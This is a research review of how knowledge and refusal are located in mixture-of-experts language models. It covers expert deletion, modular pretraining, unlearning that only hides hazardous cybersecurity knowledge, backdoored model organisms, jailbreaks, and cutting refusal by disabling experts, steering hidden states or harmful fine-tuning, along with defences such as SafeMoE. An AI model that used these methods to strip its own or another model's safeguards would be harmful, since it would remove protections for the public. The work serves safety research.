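The paper emphasises the last row, which applies to a developer who fine-tunes the full model privately and deletes the experts just before release. The third row applies to someone who downloads the published version and fine-tunes it. In that case, more than half of the lost score came back without any biology in the training data, though the result is still 15 points better than RMU. The order was the same for Intern-S2 (64.6 per cent for fine-tuning after deletion and 55.0 per cent for fine-tuning before it) and Gemma (55.7 and 41.3 per cent). The test measures accidental relearning, since a person who wanted the knowledge back would train on the subject itself.

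The models in the last two rows began from the same cleaned weights and differed only in whether the new experts were present during training. When the new experts were present, much of the relearned knowledge went into them and was lost once they were deleted; otherwise it went into the rest of the model. So where fine-tuning puts a behaviour depends on where the router sends the relevant tokens during training, and the same fine-tune could produce quite a different map if it started from a model with different routing.

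### Separating knowledge from the start of training

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, avoid having to move knowledge by controlling where it goes during pre-training. The work comes mainly from the company AE Studio, with co-authors at Anthropic. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds one small module per sensitive subject to each feed-forward block of an otherwise ordinary model. The layer's output is

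$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $E_1$ is the large core block, which always runs, the other $E_i$ are the small modules, and each $m_i$ is 0 or 1. The developers set the $m_i$ themselves for a whole model at a time.

The conference version of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes the method as a gradient-routed mixture-of-experts, but the model has no learned router or per-token expert selection. A routing map of it would only show the developers' settings.

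During training, each batch's label determines which weights update. On a virology batch, the core and the virology module both run. The module always updates, while the rest of the model updates only some of the time, with a probability of 0.5 in the experiments on real text. On a general batch, the core and the other shared weights update, and the software occasionally switches on a random module as well, so that the core learns to work with or without it. The virology module therefore holds much of the virology-specific knowledge, but by design some of that knowledge also enters the shared weights.

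Roland and colleagues measure success with a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary training run that would give the same prediction loss. In a small test with children's stories, they treated four story topics as sensitive. With the right module switched on, a model reached a ratio of 0.95 on that topic, against 0.96 for a model trained on that topic and no other sensitive one. With its module switched off, one topic scored 0.61, against 0.65 for a model that had never seen it. Such a model still scores well above zero because most of what it needs to predict one kind of story comes from other stories. An analyst who deletes the correct module should therefore expect the ability to fall to the level of an untaught model, which may be above zero.

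They then trained models of 800 million weights on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million tokens of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, with Lisp standing in for a specialised codebase. Each subject's module had 49 million weights. Switching a module off removed its subject about as well as leaving the subject out of training. In models from 50 million to 5 billion weights, the performance gap on the removed subjects widened as the models grew, while the loss of performance on everything else stayed small.

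To test relearning, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, from the removed subject. The models resisted relearning about as well as models that had never seen the subject, and much better than models treated with unlearning after training. This test is harsher than Jin and colleagues' because it uses material from the removed subject, but it is also far shorter, so the two sets of results can't be ranked against each other.

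GRAM requires training from scratch, whereas REX works on a finished model. But GRAM is better for testing maps, because the researcher sets both the modules and the amount of leakage into shared weights. REX starts with knowledge already spread through the model and removes only part of it from its original locations. If a mapping method cannot find the virology module in a GRAM model, there is little reason to trust it to find a naturally learned virology expert.

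### Planted behaviours

A model organism is a model that researchers train to have a hidden behaviour so that others can practise finding it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared every feed-forward neuron in fine-tuned model organisms with the same neuron in the original model. Their model organisms had backdoors (a behaviour that appears only with a trigger), emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour after narrow training) and subliminal learning (a trait picked up from another model's output that doesn't mention it).

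They describe each neuron by the passages that activate it most and by what it adds to the model's output, then use a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose among the neurons. They report that the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, including through methods that start from the weights alone. They attribute this to fine-tuning reusing functions that neurons already had after pre-training. If so, an auditor has a good chance of recognising a planted behaviour, because the changed neurons already had a readable meaning. But the weights may not need to change much, so a map cell that covers a whole expert could show little change.

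Planted behaviours are probably easier to find than the changes in an ordinary fine-tune. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) show that training on a narrow subject leaves a strong bias in a model's activations. The difference in activations between the original and fine-tuned models on the first few tokens of random, unrelated text was enough to reveal the subject. A model organism trained only on examples of its planted behaviour is a narrow fine-tune of this kind. A publisher's variant trained on a broad mixture with a small share of unwelcome examples would give an auditor a weaker signal, so success with model organisms is better treated as an upper limit on how well the same method would work on such a variant.

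### Unlearning that hides knowledge

Shone and Dunlap also studied 23 publicly available models whose developers had tried to make them forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models' accuracy on WMDP-Cyber, the standard multiple-choice test, had dropped towards the level of guessing while their general ability held up. Shone and Dunlap then compared the probability each model gave to the text of each possible answer. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions the original model had got right.

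The unlearning methods had hidden the knowledge in two ways. Those that did best on the standard test worked much like a backdoor. Some neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text, and their output added noise that disrupted how the model calculated the answer. A modest change in weights can do this because a neuron's value is the product of two readings of the hidden state, so making each reading five times larger makes the value about 25 times larger. Other methods, including gradient ascent (training the model to predict the hazardous text badly), let the model work out the answer in its middle layers and then suppressed it near the end. This suppression also damaged the model's handling of other text.

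In some of the models, restoring a small group of changed neurons to their original weights brought back the lost answers, while restoring randomly chosen neurons did almost nothing. Inc. Russia reports that the group was a few dozen neurons out of about 460,000. Comparing weights and activations would have found these neurons, and the random control would have confirmed them. But an auditor who labelled them "cybersecurity knowledge" would be wrong, because they block that knowledge rather than store it. The knowledge is in weights that the unlearning left mostly unchanged, so it doesn't appear on a map of changes.

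The models also seem to have had no experts, because 460,000 neurons matches 32 layers with a single feed-forward block of 14,336 neurons each, the size of dense models such as Llama 3 8B. Mixtral has eight experts of that width per layer, so it has eight times as many neurons. The neuron results therefore don't show whether unlearning in a mixture-of-experts model would also concentrate its obstruction in a few places, or whether the router would contribute by sending cybersecurity text to different experts.

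Jin and colleagues' relearning tests supply some of the missing evidence, because all three of their models are mixture-of-experts models. The fine-tuning that undid most of RMU's effect on Qwen3.5 could not have taught the model much biology, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. On Intern-S2, fine-tuning after RMU raised the biology score from 37.4 to 82.0 per cent, within three points of the original model's score after the same fine-tuning. Qwen3.5's score hardly recovered after NPO, another unlearning method, but only because NPO had removed so little.

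The 14 models that kept their knowledge on Shone and Dunlap's measure might still be of little help to an attacker, but the researchers didn't test this. The correct answer ranked low in the other nine, but that doesn't prove the knowledge is gone, because fine-tuning might bring it back there too.

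## Is refusal of harmful requests concentrated in a few experts?

Developers can choose which new experts will hold hazardous knowledge, but they don't choose where safety training puts refusal. Researchers have to infer its location, usually by switching experts off and counting the harmful requests that the model still declines. Their results seem to conflict. Disabling 12 of the 6,144 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B removed almost a quarter of its refusals in one experiment, but disabling 10 experts in the same model removed almost none in another.

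Some of the conflict comes from the word "concentrated". It can mean that a few experts account for most refusals, or only that they matter much more to refusal than a typical expert does, which can be true even if they don't account for most refusals.

### Twelve experts out of 6,144

The best-known evidence for concentration is *SAFEx* (2025), in which Lai, Liao and colleagues compared three sets of prompts: harmful requests from several published benchmarks, the same requests rewritten as jailbreaks (prompts worded to get round a model's safety training), and harmless prompts. For each set, they counted how often the router selected each expert, including while the model was writing its answer.

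A ranking of experts from one sample of prompts depends partly on which prompts happened to be in it. Lai and colleagues therefore borrowed a statistical technique called stability selection. They drew several samples from the same set, listed the most-used experts in each, and kept only the experts on every list:

$$\mathcal{E}(X)=\bigcap_{k=1}^{K}\text{Top-}N\big(X^{(k)}\big)$$

where $X^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th sample and $\text{Top-}N$ gives its $N$ most-used experts.

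They then sorted the stable experts into two groups. The detection group contains experts on the lists for both plain requests and jailbreaks, which they take to recognise harmful content however it is phrased. The control group contains experts on the list for plain requests but not the list for jailbreaks, which they take to produce the refusal, since jailbreaks often prevent it.

To test the detection group, they trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using an expert's average output. To test the control group, they stopped the router from selecting its experts and measured how often the model still refused harmful requests:

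| Model | Experts disabled | Share of routed experts | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.20% | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 0.35% | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE | 5 | 0.29% | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 0.78% | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The conference abstract describes the Qwen3 result as a 22 per cent reduction in the refusal rate. The rate fell by 22 percentage points, which is 23.5 per cent of the model's original refusals. That is a large effect for one expert in 500, so it supports the first meaning of "concentrated", but not the second, because the model still refused 71.6 per cent of the requests.

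In every model tested, classifiers that read the detection experts did better than classifiers that read five random experts from nearby positions. For the experts in the control group, the 2025 preprint does not report how refusal changes when the same number of random experts is disabled. The nearest substitute is a run without the stability step, which picked 15 experts in Qwen3. Disabling those lowered the refusal rate by 7 points, compared with 22 points for the 12 stable experts, so disabling a dozen or so busy experts does not always have as large an effect.

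A random control matters because damaging arbitrary parts of a model can also reduce refusal. *SafeEvo* (2026) tested this in three models that are not mixtures of experts. In Qwen-2.5-7B, switching off the parts linked to refusal cut the refusal rate from 61 to under 1 per cent, but switching off a random set of the same size also cut it to 23 per cent. The random set lowered refusal from 55 to 38 per cent in Llama-3-8B and raised it from 36 to 42 per cent in a Mistral model.

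The selection rule in *SAFEx* also does not fully support the names of its two expert groups, detection and control. The rule for the detection group does not exclude experts that are busy on harmless text, so an expert that processes a large share of all text would qualify. Lai and colleagues observed that the most-used experts on harmless prompts resembled those on plain harmful ones. For the control group, the counts used tokens from the model's answers, and Qwen3 refused 93.6 per cent of the plain harmful requests but only 45.2 per cent of the jailbreaks. An expert that handles the stock phrases of an apology could therefore enter the control group without having any part in the decision to refuse.

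### Choosing experts by use or by sensitivity

Siddiky, Zhu and Dong (2026), in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity*, compared chosen experts with random ones in five models. They ranked experts in two ways, each comparing 500 harmful prompts with 500 harmless ones. One ranking used the difference in how often the router selected each expert. The other used the difference in sensitivity, their term for how strongly the model's prediction of the prompt's own words depended on the router's weights for that expert. They disabled sets of experts in five sizes and labelled the answers to 100 new harmful prompts by hand.

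The table shows the largest reduction in refusals for the sets that they chose by sensitivity:

| Model | Experts disabled | Share of routed experts | Refusals before (of 100) | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5 | 2.0% | 58 | 49 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 31 | 2.2% | 94 | 82 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 35 | 2.0% | 82 | 59 |
| OLMoE | 21 | 2.1% | 34 | 9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 57 | 0.9% | 94 | 74 |

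The sets chosen by sensitivity reduced refusals more than the average of ten random sets in all 25 combinations of model and size, and more than sets chosen by use in 24. The advantage remained when the sets carried about the same share of the router's selections. At the largest such share in DeepSeekMoE, refusals fell by 23 with the sensitivity set, by 8 with the set chosen by use and by between 4 and 5 with random sets. Siddiky and colleagues also matched the number of experts in each layer, because the sensitive experts tended to be deeper in the model. The sensitivity sets still did better in 23 cases and tied in two.

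So some experts matter more to refusal than others, even compared with a proper control. But in four of the five models, between 72 and 87 per cent of the refusals remained without those experts. The exception, OLMoE, refused only a third of the requests to begin with, so its refusals may have been easier to reverse.

How often the router used an expert on harmful prompts was a poor guide to that expert's importance for refusal. In OLMoE, disabling the experts that the router favoured on harmful prompts made the model refuse more often at every set size, and so did disabling random experts. With the experts matched by layer, refusals rose from 34 to 44. A map of OLMoE coloured by use on harmful prompts would therefore have highlighted experts whose removal strengthens refusal.

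In Qwen3, Siddiky and colleagues removed 4 of the model's 94 refusals by disabling the 10 most-used experts, whereas Lai and colleagues lowered the refusal rate by 22 points by disabling 12 experts. The experiments also used different prompts and counted expert use differently, so neither is a replication of the other. But without their stability step, Lai and colleagues saw a fall of 7 points, which is close to Siddiky and colleagues' result. This suggests that the choice of experts accounts for much of the gap.

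### Small shifts across most of Mixtral

Siddiky's earlier study, *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, suggests that the handling of harmful prompts is spread across many experts. It compared how often the router chose each of Mixtral's 256 experts on 10 harmful and 10 harmless prompts. The router chose 216 experts about equally often on both sets, 22 more often on the harmless prompts and 18 more often on the harmful ones. Grouping the experts by sensitivity instead put 245 in the shared group. The busiest 174 experts accounted for 80 per cent of expert selections on harmful prompts, and the busiest 176 accounted for the same share on harmless prompts.

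The two measures also peaked at different depths. The router spread tokens least evenly in the second quarter of the layers, while the experts with the highest sensitivity were in the last few layers. Siddiky concludes that safety-relevant routing in Mixtral is subtle, depends on depth and is distributed over many experts.

The intervention disabled five experts that were more active on harmless prompts, an odd choice if refusal belongs to the experts that harmful prompts favour. It weakened refusal all the same:

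| Outcome on 100 harmful prompts | Experts chosen by use | Experts chosen by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals before | 24 | 34 |
| Refusals after | 14 | 22 |
| Refused before, not after | 18 | 15 |
| Refused after, not before | 8 | 3 |

The last two rows are more informative than the totals. With the experts chosen by use, 26 answers changed category, 8 of them to refusals. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8 per cent of the time. For the experts chosen by sensitivity, the figure is under 1 per cent. The experiments included no random sets of experts for comparison, and the unmodified model refused 24 prompts in one run and 34 in the other, a difference as large as the effect in the first run.

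Mixtral's refusal rate varies even more between studies. The unmodified model refused 24 or 34 prompts here, 58 of 100 in *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* and 70.8 per cent in *SAFEx*. The studies use different prompts and different rules for labelling a refusal, so the drops in refusal are not directly comparable between them either.

The evidence that refusal is spread across experts in Mixtral is therefore suggestive at best. Ten prompts per group can miss experts that respond only to some kinds of harm. An expert that the router uses equally on both sets may also compute different things on each, so refusal could still arise inside it.

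### Refusal that bypasses the experts

None of these experiments measures how much refusal depends on attention or on earlier layers. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, tried to separate the experts' part from the rest. They started from Arditi and colleagues' finding that, in models without experts, hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts differ along a consistent direction. Shifting the hidden state against that direction makes the model answer requests it would otherwise decline.

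Marbut and colleagues found the same in gpt-oss-20b, Mixtral and OLMoE, which then answered 66 to 94 per cent of harmful requests. They repeated the experiment with directions computed only from the outputs of one expert, or of all the experts in one layer. If the experts' outputs carried the whole refusal signal, these directions should work as well as the one from the full hidden state.

On average, a direction from the best single expert anywhere in the model was 78 per cent as effective, but one from the same layer that worked best for the full hidden state was only 54 per cent as effective. These percentages include the requests that each model answered without any intervention. That matters a great deal for OLMoE, which already answered 64 per cent of them, and for Mixtral, which answered 46. Subtracting those answers lowers the two averages to about 73 and 45 per cent. The same correction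 gives the following approximate shares of the full effect, for experts in the layer that worked best for the hidden state:

| Model | One expert, no system prompt | All experts in the layer, no system prompt | One expert, safety prompt | All experts in the layer, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 65% | 85% | 16% | 52% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | none | 36% | none | 2% |
| OLMoE | 90% | 58% | 89% | 61% |

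The safety prompt is a paragraph of general instructions to be helpful but avoid harmful content. With this prompt, the experts' share fell sharply in gpt-oss and almost vanished in Mixtral. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention produces refusals that follow from written instructions, while the experts store refusals learned in training. They did not test attention separately, so this is still a hypothesis.

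Each share measures how well a direction from one part of the model works when the researchers push the model along it, after searching for the most effective strength. The shares are not contributions to a fixed total, since one expert in OLMoE did better than all the experts in its layer together. Marbut and colleagues also made each expert process every token, including tokens that the router would never send to it. An expert may therefore yield a useful direction without normally taking part in refusal.

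In Marbut and colleagues' routing maps for gpt-oss, the apparent concentration depends largely on how experts are counted. When only the highest-scoring expert for each token is counted, a few experts show large differences in use between harmful and harmless prompts and many show little, as *SAFEx* would suggest. But gpt-oss uses four experts per token with nearly equal weights, the first on average just 1.1 times the fourth. When Marbut and colleagues counted all four, the concentration largely disappeared.

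They also compared directions from experts with large routing differences with directions from experts chosen at random among the rest. In gpt-oss without a system prompt, the model answered 32 per cent of requests on average with the first set of directions and 12 per cent with the random experts' directions. The figures were 27 and 28 per cent in OLMoE, and 25 and 23 per cent in Mixtral. With the safety prompt, the random experts' directions led Mixtral to answer more requests. Routing differences therefore helped identify useful experts in one of the three models.

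### Many small experts or a few large ones?

Marbut and colleagues suggest that Mixtral looks different because it has eight large experts per layer, so each may have had to learn many functions, while models with dozens of small experts had room for some to specialise. Each expert has about 176 million weights in Mixtral, 25 million in gpt-oss and 6 million in OLMoE. Without a system prompt, the smaller a model's experts were, the larger the share of the steering effect that one expert recovered.

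Differences in expert size distort the counts. A Mixtral expert has as many weights as 37 Qwen3 experts, so the two Mixtral experts in the *SAFEx* table contain more than six times as many weights as the 12 Qwen3 experts. An average Mixtral expert also receives a quarter of all tokens, compared with 6 per cent for an average Qwen3 expert, so switching off a Mixtral expert disturbs far more of the computation. Auditors comparing models should report the shares of weights and tokens affected alongside the number of experts.

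Expert size does not explain the rest of the disagreement. The widest gap, between 22 points and 4, arose within a single model. Disabling about 1 per cent of experts removed a fifth of Qwen3's refusals, while disabling about 2 per cent removed three quarters of OLMoE's, although the two models have experts of similar size. Lai and colleagues found falls of about 20 points in all four of their models, regardless of expert size.

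Safety training may also affect how concentrated refusal is. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) agree in *MESA* that safety usually sits in few experts, but they trained models to share it among more experts while keeping the routing of ordinary text stable. These models withstood the loss of their five or ten most safety-critical experts better than the originals did. In DeepSeek, an attack that manipulates routing succeeded 22.7 per cent of the time after an established reinforcement-learning method, 15.4 per cent after training based on *SAFEx* and never after their training. If training can spread refusal out, two models with identical experts can differ in how concentrated it is.

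Separating the two explanations would require models with the same total size and safety training but different numbers of experts. Xin trained similar families of models, but without safety training, to study near-ties in routing. Existing comparisons are between Mixtral, gpt-oss, OLMoE and Qwen3, which differ in their experts, data, developer and strength of refusal all at once.

### Harmful prompts differ in more than harm

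A map that compares harmful with harmless prompts highlights every expert that responds to any difference between them. Harmful requests mention weapons, drugs and fraud more often, and the two kinds of prompt tend to come from different collections with their own styles. Siddiky and colleagues, for example, took 500 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 500 harmless ones from Aegis 2.0, so an expert could rank highly because it handles phrasing typical of one collection. They also tested the chosen experts on harmful prompts from Aegis 2.0 and showed that the effect on refusal carries over, but the ranking itself still mixes harm with style.

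*RASET* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of such a difference comes from the topic. It made three comparisons using the Jensen–Shannon divergence (0 for identical distributions over experts, higher the more they differ) and the number of shared experts among the eight most used in each layer.

In the first comparison, the model read the same harmful request twice, once followed by a refusal and once by a compliant answer. In GPT-OSS, the two answers shared 7.9 of the eight experts, while refusals of two different requests shared 5.3. The figures were similar in DeepSeek-V2 (7.8 and 5.8) and closer together in Qwen3 (7.2 and 6.7).

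The second experiment put a phrase that induces refusal in front of harmless coding and translation requests. The phrase changed routing little, with a divergence of 0.01 for coding and 0.03 for translation. The routing divergence between a refused coding request and a refused translation request was 0.34.

The third comparison paired harmful requests with harmless rewrites that had the same structure, such as a plan to hack a government database and a plan to protect it. The matched pairs differed by 0.10, compared with 0.24 for random pairs of harmful requests.

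Zhang and colleagues conclude that routing follows topic, and that refusal happens largely inside experts that would process the request anyway. They also weakened refusal by changing a few experts without changing the router, which fits that view. The matched pairs leave some doubt, though. A divergence of 0.10 is more than two fifths of the divergence between unrelated requests, so intent, or the few words that carry it, does affect routing. The study also used only seven pairs, some of them loosely matched. And the list of most-used experts over a whole answer can stay the same even when many individual tokens go to different experts.

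An analyst can control for topic by including both harmful and harmless requests about each subject, such as chemistry, finance and computing. Only experts that respond to harm within every subject are then candidates for a general role in refusal. *SAFEx* keeps the topic constant between each plain request and the jailbreak that restates it, but the two differ in wording and usually in how the model responds.

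### Three hundred false alarms

Even with perfectly matched prompts, a large grid produces coloured cells by chance. Suppose an analyst tests each of Qwen3's 6,144 experts for a difference in use between harmful and harmless prompts, and calls a result significant if it would arise by chance 5 per cent of the time. If no expert truly responds to harm, the expected number of significant results is

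$$6{,}144 \times 0.05 \approx 307$$

If 40 experts respond and the test finds all of them, the analyst has about 345 candidates, of which about 305 are false positives. Dependence between the tests doesn't change the expected number of false positives, but it can make the actual number vary much more. Routing tests are always dependent because experts compete for the same tokens. Tokens within a prompt aren't independent either, so it is safer to count prompts than tokens.

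The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 per cent by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.000008 and keeps the chance of any false result below 5 per cent. That can miss real but modest effects. A less strict method is to test the 345 candidates again on new prompts, which would leave about 15 of the 305 false ones. A third sample would leave fewer than one. The analyst can also shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless" among the prompts many times and redraw the map each time. The number of coloured cells in the shuffled maps shows how many to expect by chance.

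Stability selection is a version of the second remedy. If the rankings were pure noise and each list held 200 experts, a given expert would appear on three independent lists with probability $(200/6{,}144)^3$, and we would expect about 0.2 experts on all three. The method guards against chance but not against the problems of topic and style, because an expert that is always heavily used, or that responds to a quirk of the prompt collection, is also stable.

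Mixtral has fewer experts, but a 5 per cent test would still flag about 13 of its 256 by chance. Siddiky instead classed 40 experts as favouring one set of prompts over the other, using thresholds chosen after looking at the scores. Applying the same thresholds to two halves of the ten harmless prompts would have given some idea of how many experts would be classed this way when neither half contains harmful prompts.

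### Rerouting and damage

Disabling a candidate expert through the router sends its tokens to another expert and can also change routing in later layers. Refusal may then drop because of the substitute expert, or because general damage has left the model less able to follow its training, so the drop doesn't prove that the candidate was responsible for refusal.

A refusal count alone can make steering seem to remove refusal almost cleanly, even when many of the model's responses are neither refusals nor answers. When Marbut and colleagues steered gpt-oss with a direction from one expert, in the layer that worked best for the hidden state, the model refused only 3 per cent of harmful requests and gave a substantive answer to 38 per cent. Its responses to the other 59 per cent were incoherent, off the subject or otherwise neither a refusal nor an answer. The unmodified model never produced such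 responses.

Siddiky and colleagues labelled incoherent answers separately and found none, either on harmful prompts or on 100 harmless ones, so broken output is unlikely to explain their results. They did not measure knowledge, reasoning or instruction-following, any of which could have got worse while the answers stayed coherent.

The controls for transplants (matched random experts and a run that replays the original routing) are useful here too, as are ordinary ability tests before and after. It also helps to replace the expert's output with its average over many prompts instead of blocking the expert. The router then still selects the expert, so no other expert takes its place, and the model loses only the part of the output that is specific to the prompt.

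### Experts that pass the signal on

An expert can pass all of these tests and still not be where refusal is stored. For example, an attention head in an early layer might mark a request as harmful, and an expert ten layers later might turn that mark into the first words of an apology. Disabling either one would stop the refusal, so masking can't show which of the two, if either, stores what the model learned about harmful requests in safety training.

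The classifiers in *SAFEx* can't show that the chosen experts themselves detect harm. An expert computes its output for a token from the hidden state it receives, so whatever a classifier can learn about harm from the output was already present in the input. The expert may have made that information easier to read, which would be a contribution. An analyst could test this by training a second classifier on the expert's inputs. If it does just as well, the detection happened earlier. Lai and colleagues compared their chosen experts with random experts, which shows that the chosen ones carry more information about harm, but not that they produce it.

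The next step is to swap hidden states between matched harmful and harmless prompts. The analyst runs the harmful request but gives the expert the hidden states from the harmless one. If the model stops refusing, the expert's effect depends on a signal from earlier layers. The reverse swap tests whether the expert triggers refusal of a harmless request when given that signal. An expert that responds to both swaps is part of the path from that signal to refusal, and the analyst can repeat the swaps in earlier layers to find where the signal begins.

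Locating the part of refusal learned in tuning requires versions of the model from before and after tuning. OLMoE is a good subject because its developers published it before and after the instruction tuning that raised its refusal scores. Transplanting the tuned versions of the candidate experts into the untuned model would show whether they are enough to produce the extra refusals. Lai and colleagues strengthened refusal under adversarial prompts by adjusting only the experts they selected. But as with facts, successfully editing a behaviour in one place does not show that the original training stored it there.

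## When fine-tuning weakens refusal, did the experts change or the routing?

Fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when none of the training examples is harmful. In *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) trained three mixture-of-experts models on 5,500 everyday instructions, and the models then gave more unsafe answers to harmful requests. The increase was much larger when the training data was 5,000 dialogue-summarising exercises mixed with 500 harmful examples. After this training, OLMoE gave unsafe answers to 62 per cent of a standard set of harmful requests, up from none.

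Fine-tuning can weaken refusal in two broad ways. It may send harmful prompts to other experts, so the ones that used to produce the refusal no longer run. Or the same experts may still run but respond differently, because training changed their weights or the hidden states they receive. The two cases need different repairs, since restoring the old routing does little if the experts no longer produce the refusal.

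### Measuring drift on harmful prompts

Kim and colleagues compare the two versions at the last token of each harmful instruction. Their measure, the routing drift, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original softmax shares $q_i$ of a layer's experts and the new ones $q'_i$:

$$d=\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,\log\frac{q_i}{q'_i}$$

The drift is zero when the shares match and grows as they move apart. In the earlier example of a layer with four experts and scores of 2.10, 1.52, 1.50 and −1.00, raising the third score to 1.53 makes expert C replace expert B, but the drift is less than 0.0001. Raising it to 2.50 causes the same replacement with a drift of 0.11. Swaps between nearly tied experts therefore add very little to the drift.

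Kim and colleagues tracked drift during training in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Drift grew throughout both the harmless and the harmful fine-tunes, but more in the harmful ones. It correlated strongly with the share of answers that a classifier model judged unsafe. But both quantities rise as training goes on, so they would correlate even if drift did not cause the unsafe answers. The two fine-tunes also taught different tasks, so the harmful examples may not account for all of the extra drift. Drift was measured only on harmful instructions, so it may have been just as large on harmless ones.

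In OLMoE, the drift was much larger in the upper layers. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because models tend to distinguish harmful content only after their middle layers. Another possible reason is that the main experiments used LoRA adapters on attention alone, a recipe that Wang, Li and Li also found to move routing strongly in the final layers.

The fine-tuning recipe also limits what the correlation can show. It froze the experts and routers, so a map of their weight changes would have been blank even though the model's unsafe answers rose by 62 percentage points. The altered hidden states that caused the routing drift also reached the experts the router still selected, so the routing and those experts' outputs changed together.

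### A penalty on drift

Kim and colleagues' defence, SafeMoE, adds a penalty to fine-tuning that pulls the routing of harmful prompts back towards the original:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\operatorname*{mean}_{x,\,l}\; D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{softmax}\big(z_l(x)/\tau\big)\,\Big\Vert\,\text{softmax}\big(z'_l(x)/\tau\big)\Big)$$

Here $z_l(x)$ and $z'_l(x)$ are the original and current router scores in layer $l$ at the last token of the harmful instruction $x$. A temperature $\tau$ below 1 magnifies the gaps between scores, which concentrates the penalty on the highest-ranked experts. Kim and colleagues chose the smallest $\tau$ that reduced task accuracy by no more than 1 per cent.

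The penalty needs only 100 harmful instructions, without answers. The software records the original model's routing on them once, before training. It then fine-tunes as usual, with a round of penalty steps once per pass through the data. This added about 2 per cent to OLMoE's training time.

The table compares SafeMoE with four defences that their developers designed for models without experts. It gives the percentage of unsafe answers after training on the summaries and the 500 harmful examples, with OLMoE's summarising score (higher is better) in the last column:

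| Fine-tuning method | OLMoE | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE's task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 31.8 |
| Ordinary LoRA | 62 | 49 | 70 | 49.3 |
| SafeInstr: adds safe examples | 46 | 11 | 25 | 49.5 |
| SaLoRA: starts the adapter from safe examples | 24 | 28 | 66 | 48.9 |
| Antidote: removes harmful weights afterwards | 40 | 18 | 70 | 48.7 |
| SafeDelta: keeps only some weight changes | 13 | 22 | 47 | 48.6 |
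| SafeMoE | 5 | 0 | 1 | 48.9 |

On a second task, writing database queries, SafeMoE's weakest result was in OLMoE, which gave 17 per cent unsafe answers, compared with 64 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues also trained five larger models on 500 purely harmful examples. The models gave 67 to 84 per cent unsafe answers after ordinary fine-tuning and 2 to 8 per cent after SafeMoE. With SafeMoE, four of the five stayed within two points of their original score on a general knowledge test. The fifth, gpt-oss-20b, fell from 85.4 to 79.6 with the penalty and to 77.5 without it.

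### Was fixed routing enough?

Keeping routing close to the original was nearly enough to preserve refusal in these tests, but this doesn't show that the choice of experts preserved it. Attention was the only part being trained, so the penalty could reduce routing drift only by moving the hidden states back towards their original values. That also restored part of the input to every expert.

In OLMoE, the penalty can constrain the hidden state along at most 63 directions in each layer, because the router computes 64 logits and the softmax ignores any shift common to all of them. Marbut and colleagues found that shifting the hidden state along a single direction could stop most refusals in the same model. If that direction overlaps with the ones the router depends on, the penalty would protect refusal even if which experts ran had no effect on refusal.

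Kim and colleagues also trained all of OLMoE's weights. Unsafe answers rose to 58 per cent without the penalty and to 2 per cent with it, and they take this as confirmation that routing is central to safety. But the penalty steps could also update every weight, so they may have repaired attention and the lower layers' experts as well as the routing. The finished models also gave the top-ranked experts a larger share on harmful prompts than the original models had, so the penalty did not simply hold routing in place. This may be why Qwen1.5-MoE ended up slightly safer than it began.

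Other experiments suggest that routing changes alone do not explain weakened refusal. Zhang and colleagues found that refusing and complying answers to the same request use largely the same experts, a pattern *RARE* (2026) also reports. Zhang and colleagues also weakened refusal without changing the router. These results need not contradict SafeMoE's, because Kim and colleagues measured the one token where the model starts to reply, and comparisons over a whole answer can miss a change there.

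Shared experts offer a different check because rerouting cannot bypass them. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026), in *SEAL*, trained only the shared experts of four models to prefer safe answers, using adapters that amount to at most 0.25 per cent of each model's weights. They then fine-tuned the protected and unprotected models on 300 harmful examples, with all the weights free to change. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with:

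| Model | Original | Shared experts trained | Original, after harmful fine-tuning | Shared experts trained, after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 | 15.6 | 86.9 | 74.3 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 61.3 | 8.5 | 94.1 | 86.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 | 2.4 | 77.8 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 | 1.1 | 53.2 | 47.1 |

Harmful fine-tuning removed most of the protection that the shared experts provided, although the protected models remained somewhat safer. If the fine-tuning had only steered prompts away from safe experts, that protection should have survived. The experiment doesn't show whether the harmful training rewrote the shared experts, changed their input or made the routed experts' output outweigh theirs.

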